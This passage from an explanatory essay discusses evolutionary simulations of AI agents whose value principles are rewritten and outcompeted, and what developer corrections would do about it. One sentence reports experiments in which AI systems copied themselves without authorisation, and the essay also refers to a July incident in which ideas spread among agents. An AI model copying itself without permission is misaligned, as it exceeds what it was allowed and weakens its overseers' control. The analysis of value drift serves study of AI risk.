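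A short calculation shows why strict enforcement fails. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with one another, and a share *u* of farms is selfish. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability *u* and invests everything. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − *u* and invests half. Selfish farms expand faster when

*u* > (1 − *u*)/2

which means when they make up more than a third of the population. Enforcers need more than two-thirds to win it back. A few selfish farms can't invade, but a run of unlucky revisions is far more likely to carry the population past the first threshold than the second.

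In Chassang's theoretical solution, enforcers share nothing and trade with everyone while they are a minority, so they lose nothing by being rare. Chassang proves that with this strategy, every farm would be an enforcer at least half the time, provided there is only one selfish type and mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions. The simulation did worse, probably because there are many more ways for a revision to weaken a principle than to restore it.

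This durability has a drawback, because sharing that stops when too few others share is closer to a convention than to a value. Chassang replies that a principle with an exception for survival may preserve more of the underlying commitment than an unconditional one whose followers die out. The beer totals support this, at least over 100 rounds.

The game does not show how much of the decline was due to selection. Each round, one slot in ten has a 25% chance of being rewritten, so any given principle has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten. At that rate, only about 8% of lineages would still have the original sharing principle after 100 rounds, even if generosity were no disadvantage. Selection alone would also be enough to cause the decline. If altruists gave away exactly half their beer and every trade succeeded, selfish farms would grow from 1% of the population to a majority in 15 rounds.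 A neutral version like Pilgrim's, with new farms awarded at random, would help to separate the effects of rewriting and selection.

### From simulated farms to deployed systems

Chassang set the rates of death and rewriting high to reduce the computation the simulation needed, so its 100 rounds don't correspond to any particular length of calendar time. More importantly, nobody in the game restores a lost principle, whereas a developer can give every new session the original constitution. Suppose developers restored the sharing principle each round in 10% of the farms that had lost it. If rewriting were the only cause of loss, the share of farms with the principle would settle at 80%, according to the one-parent equation. If selfish farms also expanded twice as fast, the share would settle well below half, so developers would have to make corrections more often when a value puts its holders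 at a disadvantage.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects more broadly, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that AI development resembles livestock breeding more than evolution in the wild, because people set the benchmarks and decide which systems to copy. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders of complex systems can judge only behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but disagree about how close it is.

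Boudry's description fits today's commercial models better than the farming game does. Chassang concedes that there is no report of agents in the July incident using resources to make full copies of themselves, and that what spread was ideas. The simulation by Willis and colleagues is closer to current practice, since it only requires users to copy instructions that worked for someone else. It still leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and its agents could not communicate or build reputations. The games are therefore better evidence about which values are vulnerable (those that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage) than about how soon deployed systems might lose them.
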